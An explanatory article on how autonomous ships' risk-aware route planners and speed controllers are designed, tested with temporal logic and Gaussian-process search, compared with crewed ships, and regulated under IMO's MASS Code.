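Kristensen and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters for an autonomous surface vehicle that follows an autonomous underwater vehicle. They compared expected economic loss, individual risk (the risk to a single person) and the probability of a hazardous event, which does not account for the severity of the consequences. In simulations and in field trials in the Trondheimsfjord, the metric influenced the path the vehicle planned. Choosing the metric is therefore a safety decision, and a designer should make it before the risk model is finished. The tests do not settle which metric is safest, because "safest" means something different under each one. Gezer and colleagues, citing Utne's review, describe the choice as still open.

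### Risk as a cost and as a limit

The route planner of Gezer and colleagues treats risk both as a cost and as a hard limit. In an earlier planner, described in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), Kaya, Gezer and two colleagues had used only the probabilities of collision and grounding, as a term in the cost of a path. The new one also takes severity into account. For each position it computes a collision index *r*_c and a grounding index *r*_g, both between 0 and 1, and combines them into a single risk index:

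*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*_c)(1 − *r*_g).

If the collision index is 0.05 and the grounding index is 0.02, the combined index is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069. The formula treats the two hazards as independent, although they share causes in the underlying network.

The planner finds a route using RRT* (from "rapidly exploring random tree"), which grows a tree of possible paths outward from the ship. It picks a random point, extends the tree a short way towards it to add a new point, and connects that new point by the lowest-cost path available. If going through the new point lowers the cost of reaching its neighbours, the planner reroutes their paths through it. Along each candidate stretch, the planner estimates when the ship would arrive, moves the other vessels to their predicted positions at that time, and queries the risk model, so the risk at the same spot can differ between paths that reach it a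 minute apart.

The cost of a path is the sum of its length, its accumulated risk and a penalty for turning. With the published settings, a 45-degree turn, the sharpest the planner allows, adds as much to the cost as 75 metres of risk-free sailing. The planner also rejects any stretch on which the risk index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, even if the average is low. For example, it rejects a stretch with indices of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20, although their average is only 0.08. It takes at most three samples per stretch, so on the longest stretches, which run to 150 metres, the samples are 50 metres apart and the planner could miss a short peak between them.

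A limit of 0.15 permits a great deal of risk. On the case study's severity scale, a 15% chance of a catastrophic grounding gives an index of 0.15, and so does a 60% chance of a critical one. A grounding certain to happen and to cause moderate damage would score 16 / 256, or about 0.06, well inside the limit. The cost term would still strongly discourage such a path, since each metre of it would count 57 times as much as a risk-free metre. Because the network is uncalibrated, 0.15 does not correspond to any known level of safety.

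Gezer and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of the western entry to Kristiansund harbour, a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. They modelled the simulated ship on NTNU's 36-metre research vessel *Gunnerus*, gave it a constant speed of 3 metres per second and barred it from water less than 6 metres deep. In three successive plans from one transit, the route shifted as another vessel moved through the area.

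Much of the study concerns computing time. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. The planner had 16.7 seconds to produce each new plan, the time the ship needs to cover 50 metres. That was enough for nearly 88,000 risk calculations, or a tree of about 1,640 points, slightly more than the 1,500 in the standard settings. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points, so a tree twice as large would take four times as long. A more detailed risk model would slow each calculation and force the planner to use a smaller tree.

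The planner saves the network's results at every point in the tree, so an operator can see whether grounding or collision contributed more to the risk at a given place. Gezer and colleagues suggest passing this map of results to a remote control centre or to a supervisory risk controller like the one from 2022. The controller would complement the planner because it can change the ship's speed, while the planner chooses a path at a fixed speed.

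The simulated traffic was easy to predict because other vessels always kept their course and speed. The planner does not account for the international collision regulations, so it may pass another vessel on the side the rules forbid if the calculated risk is low enough. Gezer and colleagues propose adding the rules to the risk network, arguing that a manoeuvre other crews do not expect is dangerous even when the ships are far apart.

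## How the system was tested and what the tests show about safety

The controller evaluates options using its own figures, so evidence of its safety has to come from elsewhere. Johansen and colleagues verified the 2023 system against written safety and performance requirements, and compared its speed and manoeuvring with data from a conventional crewed ship on two coastal routes. They conclude that their method shows promising results and leads to "intelligent and safe behavior".

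"Safe" could mean that the controller reacts sensibly to risk, that it meets its designers' written requirements, that it sails much as a crew would, or that ships using it have fewer accidents. Shipowners and coastguards care most about accidents, but these are too rare for a short study to show whether the controller reduces them.

### What the chart module supplies

The controller gets the location of dangerous water from the chart-reading module, which most likely builds on the open-source Python software that Blindheim and Tor Arne Johansen published in *Electronic Navigational Charts for Visualization, Simulation, and Autonomous Ship Control* (2021). The software represents depths, reefs, shallows and ships as shapes on a map, which a program can use to calculate how far the ship is from the nearest shoal.

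Such calculations need positions in metres on a flat map. A degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometres at the equator but only about 50 at 63 degrees north, near Trondheim. The software therefore uses the transverse Mercator projection, which puts positions on a grid with little distortion inside a narrow north–south strip.

Suppose a ship has a draught of 5 metres and needs 2 metres of water under its keel. Charts give depth in bands. If one band runs from 5 to 10 metres, the software has to treat all of it as too shallow, because parts of it may be only 5 metres deep. A risk model can use evidence such as the distance to the edge of that band.

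A chart shows only what surveyors recorded, so the ship needs sensors to detect other vessels and measure the wind. An error of 50 metres in the ship's position can also make its calculated distance to a shoal wrong by up to 50 metres.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Formal verification means checking a system's behaviour against requirements written in a precise logical language. Torben notes that several other industries use formal methods to assure safety-critical systems, but the maritime industry has no tradition of doing so. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues presented a way to automate this checking for ships in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). Johansen and colleagues, including Torben, verified the 2023 system with a method also based on Gaussian processes and temporal logic.

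"Keep clear of shallow water" is too vague for a computer to check. The 2022 method uses signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Let *d*(*t*) be the ship's distance from shallow water, in metres, *t* seconds into a one-hour simulation. With an invented minimum of 100 metres, the requirement becomes

G[0, 3600] (*d*(*t*) ≥ 100),

where G means "at every moment in the interval". Software can now check thousands of runs without anyone watching them.

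The logic also provides a score, called robustness, for how comfortably a run meets the requirement. Here it is the smallest margin during the run:

*ρ* = min [*d*(*t*) − 100].

A run scores 30 if the ship's closest approach is 130 metres, and −15 if it is 85 metres, which violates the requirement. The score is more useful than a pass or fail result because it shows the margin, and a pass by 2 metres suggests that slightly worse conditions could cause a failure.

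A ship could score very well on this requirement by never leaving port, so testers need performance requirements too. An example is

F[0, 3600] (*D*(*t*) ≤ 50),

where *D* is the distance to the destination and F means "at some moment in the interval". The score is now the largest value of 50 − *D*(*t*), because arriving once is enough. To demand both, the tester joins the formulas with "and", and the combined score is the lower of the two. Both scores are in metres, so this comparison makes some sense. If one requirement concerned speed, the tester would have to decide how many metres of lost clearance are as bad as one knot too many.

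In their case study, Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues tested a collision avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. They wrote requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and obeying the international collision regulations. The regulations are hard to formalise because they rely on a mariner's judgement. Under Rule 17, for example, a vessel with right of way must initially hold its course and speed, but must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. A formula has to specify exactly when that happens, and two experienced captains might disagree about when it does.

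### Choosing the next simulation

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five factors, such as wind and current, with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which would take almost 70 days to simulate at one minute per run. The 2022 method therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for untried conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores.

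Say the tester varies only the wind and, before any simulation, expects a score of 60 metres with a standard deviation of 40. A run at a wind speed of 10 metres per second then scores 30. For an untried wind speed whose score has correlation *c* with the tested one, the model gives

predicted score = 60 + *c*(30 − 60)

standard deviation = 40√(1 − *c*²).

The table applies these formulas to two untried wind speeds, with invented correlations.

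| Wind speed | Correlation | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 0.9 | 33 m | 17 m | −2 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.1 | 57 m | 40 m | −23 m |

The predicted score at 12 metres per second is lower, but the score at 20 could be far worse because the model's prediction there is very uncertain. A tester who goes by the last column would simulate 20 next. This is one simple way to steer towards conditions with low scores or high uncertainty, as the 2022 method does. After each run, the software updates the model. It stops when a run violates the requirement, or when it has covered the whole range of conditions to the desired level of confidence.

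Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues report that the method finished in feasible time and found violations that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by brute force. Finding them is good evidence that the search works, because a test that finds no faults may just be weak.

### What statistical confidence leaves unproved

Johansen and colleagues' verification supports the claim that the controller meets its stated requirements in the simulated conditions. The method samples a limited number of runs and estimates the rest, so although the verification is called "formal", it does not prove mathematically that no violation is possible.

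A confidence level may apply to each condition separately or to all of them together, and the difference is large. If 200 conditions each had an independent 1% chance of violating a requirement, the chance of at least one violation would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. Neighbouring conditions are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but 99% confidence in each condition would still not give 99% confidence in the ship.

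The assumption that similar conditions produce similar scores is also doubtful for this controller, because it switches between separate settings. Suppose it slows the ship once the wind exceeds 14 metres per second. The ship would then pass the shoal at full speed in a wind of 13.9 but slowly at 14.1, so the scores could differ sharply. The worst score may lie just below the switch, where a smooth model would not predict it. Testers can address this by adding runs on both sides of every switching point they know about, but a controller that weighs many factors at once has many such points.

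Errors shared by the controller and the test are harder to find. If the simulator measures clearance on the same chart that the controller uses, a rock missing from that chart will not lower the score. If the simulator underestimates how far the ship drifts in a crosswind, routes that are too close to land will pass. The test also covers only written requirements, so a controller could get a perfect score for distance from shallow water without being tested for fire safety.

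The score also does not account for how often the conditions occur. A violation in a once-in-fifty-years storm counts the same as one in an ordinary breeze. Gezer and colleagues similarly point out that controllers using temporal logic to keep a ship within fixed limits do not factor in the likelihood and consequences of an event. The risk model and the formal requirements can therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The requirements can catch a dangerous approach to shore that the risk model wrongly rates as low risk, and the risk model can distinguish between two routes that both satisfy the requirements.

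After any later change to the controller, engineers must decide how much to test again. Torben's thesis proposes formal contracts, in which each component guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold. A chart module might guarantee distances accurate to within 10 metres, provided that the ship's position is accurate to within 5. Engineers could then check a replacement module against the same contract. In the risk controller, contracts would help most with the parts around the network, because it is much harder to say what a table of expert probabilities should guarantee.

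### Sailing like a crewed ship

The comparison with the crewed ship avoids some of these problems because the designers did not write the standard. Johansen and colleagues found that on both routes the controller handled speed and manoeuvring much as the existing ship's crew does.

The match between the controller's speeds and the crew's is the study's best evidence that the controller responds sensibly to risk. Its probabilities and cost weights could easily have made the ship go too slowly along an open coast or too fast through a narrow sound, and a crew's choices reflect local knowledge that may not appear in any hazard analysis. The evidence is stronger if the designers fixed the weights before looking at the crew's data. If they adjusted the controller until the speeds matched, the match shows only that it can be tuned to imitate a crew, and they would need to test it on another route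 to find out whether the same settings work elsewhere.

Even a perfect match would not make the two ships equally safe. Suppose both lose engine power while passing a shoal at the same speed and distance. The chance of restarting the engine before grounding might be 90% with engineers on board and 60% without them. The crewed ship would then ground in 10% of such failures and the unmanned one in 40%. An unmanned ship might therefore have to sail more slowly or farther from land than a crewed one to be as safe.

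The comparison is also a poor way to show that the controller is safer than a crew. Any advantage the controller has should appear in situations that crews misjudge. On the *Helge Ingstad*, the officer of the watch didn't understand that the tanker was moving, even when the tanker radioed to ask for a change of course. A controller that behaved like that crew would have failed. Ordinary voyages contain few such situations, so they mostly test whether the controller can do what competent crews already do.

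### Would there be fewer accidents?

Measuring an autonomous ship's safety by counting accidents would take a very long time. Suppose ships of a certain type run aground on one voyage in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous ship runs aground less often, a tester would need about 30,000 voyages, or one a day for 82 years, without a single grounding. A fleet could complete the voyages sooner, but the results could be combined only if all its ships ran the same software throughout.

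This is one reason to rely on simulation. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* adds that highly automated ships depend on increasingly complex combinations of systems and software, and that real-life testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. In SEAOPS, a project on fishing vessel navigation, DNV set out to develop an automatic tool for large-scale simulation-based testing, so its interest in this kind of testing goes beyond its part in funding ORCAS.

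Supporters of autonomous ships often point to human error. Gezer and colleagues cite European Maritime Safety Agency figures showing that 54.2% of the accidents and incidents investigated in the EU and the European Economic Area between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action as an accident event. They add that the remaining accidents could be more severe without a crew on board to contain the damage. If automation prevented half of the accidents that involve human action and introduced no new ones, the number of accidents would fall by about 27%. But if the remaining accidents did 37% more harm on average, total harm would not fall. Automation also introduces new errors, such as mistaking an iceberg for a cargo ship.

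Utne's case for the approach also applies to ships with crews. In the 2024 interview with Norwegian SciTech News, she said that risk models could help a ship decide when to speed up or slow down based on several factors, including the weather forecast. This could plausibly prevent accidents on crewed ships, assuming, as she put it, that crews actually use the systems and find them user-friendly. She also described autonomy as still at a relatively low level of maturity.

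Some of the testing has moved from simulation to the water. Utne said that researchers in ORCAS and its sister project UNLOCK had run experiments on *Grethe*, her department's unmanned surface vessel. Kristensen and colleagues also tested their risk metrics on a real vessel in the Trondheimsfjord. Such tests can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as noisy sensors, but a handful of trials can't measure an accident rate. Utne said the next step was more thorough field studies with several other vessels present at once. Those would test the predictions of other vessels' behaviour, which the 2020 hazard analysis had identified as a source of unsafe routes.

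### What regulators ask for

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the MASS Code, its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), designers and operators must achieve the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. The code applies to cargo ships and strongly emphasizes risk assessment and robust system design. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and is non-mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

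DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes the code as goal-based. Such codes set the result a ship must achieve and leave the technical solution largely to the designer. This suits an unusual design like the NTNU controller, because regulators don't first have to write a rule for Bayesian networks. However, the designer must show that the design meets the goal.

A crewed ship is therefore the right reference point, but Johansen and colleagues compared movement rather than safety, which is what the code is about. Gezer and colleagues write that both the code and DNV's 2024 guidelines, which aim for safety comparable to or better than that of crewed vessels, require verification that a given operation is sufficiently safe. The 2023 verification comes closer to doing this than the route comparison does, provided that the written requirements capture what "sufficiently safe" means for that operation.

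Verification is part of the definition of an autonomous ship. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis based on an advanced draft, quotes a definition that covers ships whose systems were "designed and proved" to be controlled without human assistance. IMO uses "designed and verified" in its own summary. The code can apply to such a ship even with a crew on board.

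The controller's own risk estimate can't prove that the ship is safe, because a network that underestimates the danger of fog will also rate the ship's risk in fog as acceptable. A regulator needs an assessment that doesn't share this error. The tool that DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency could provide part of that assessment, because analysts using it examine the hazards and the measures against them before they evaluate the risk, and they don't rely on failure probabilities for software.

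The code also leaves the master with overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from shore. If a supervisory risk controller chooses the speed, the master still answers for it and needs to be able to tell why the controller chose it. Neither a robustness score nor a match with a crew's speed shows whether a person ashore could notice a bad decision and correct it in time.

The rules are likely to become stricter as evidence accumulates. IMO plans an experience-building phase and will use the results to develop a mandatory code in 2028. It expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.
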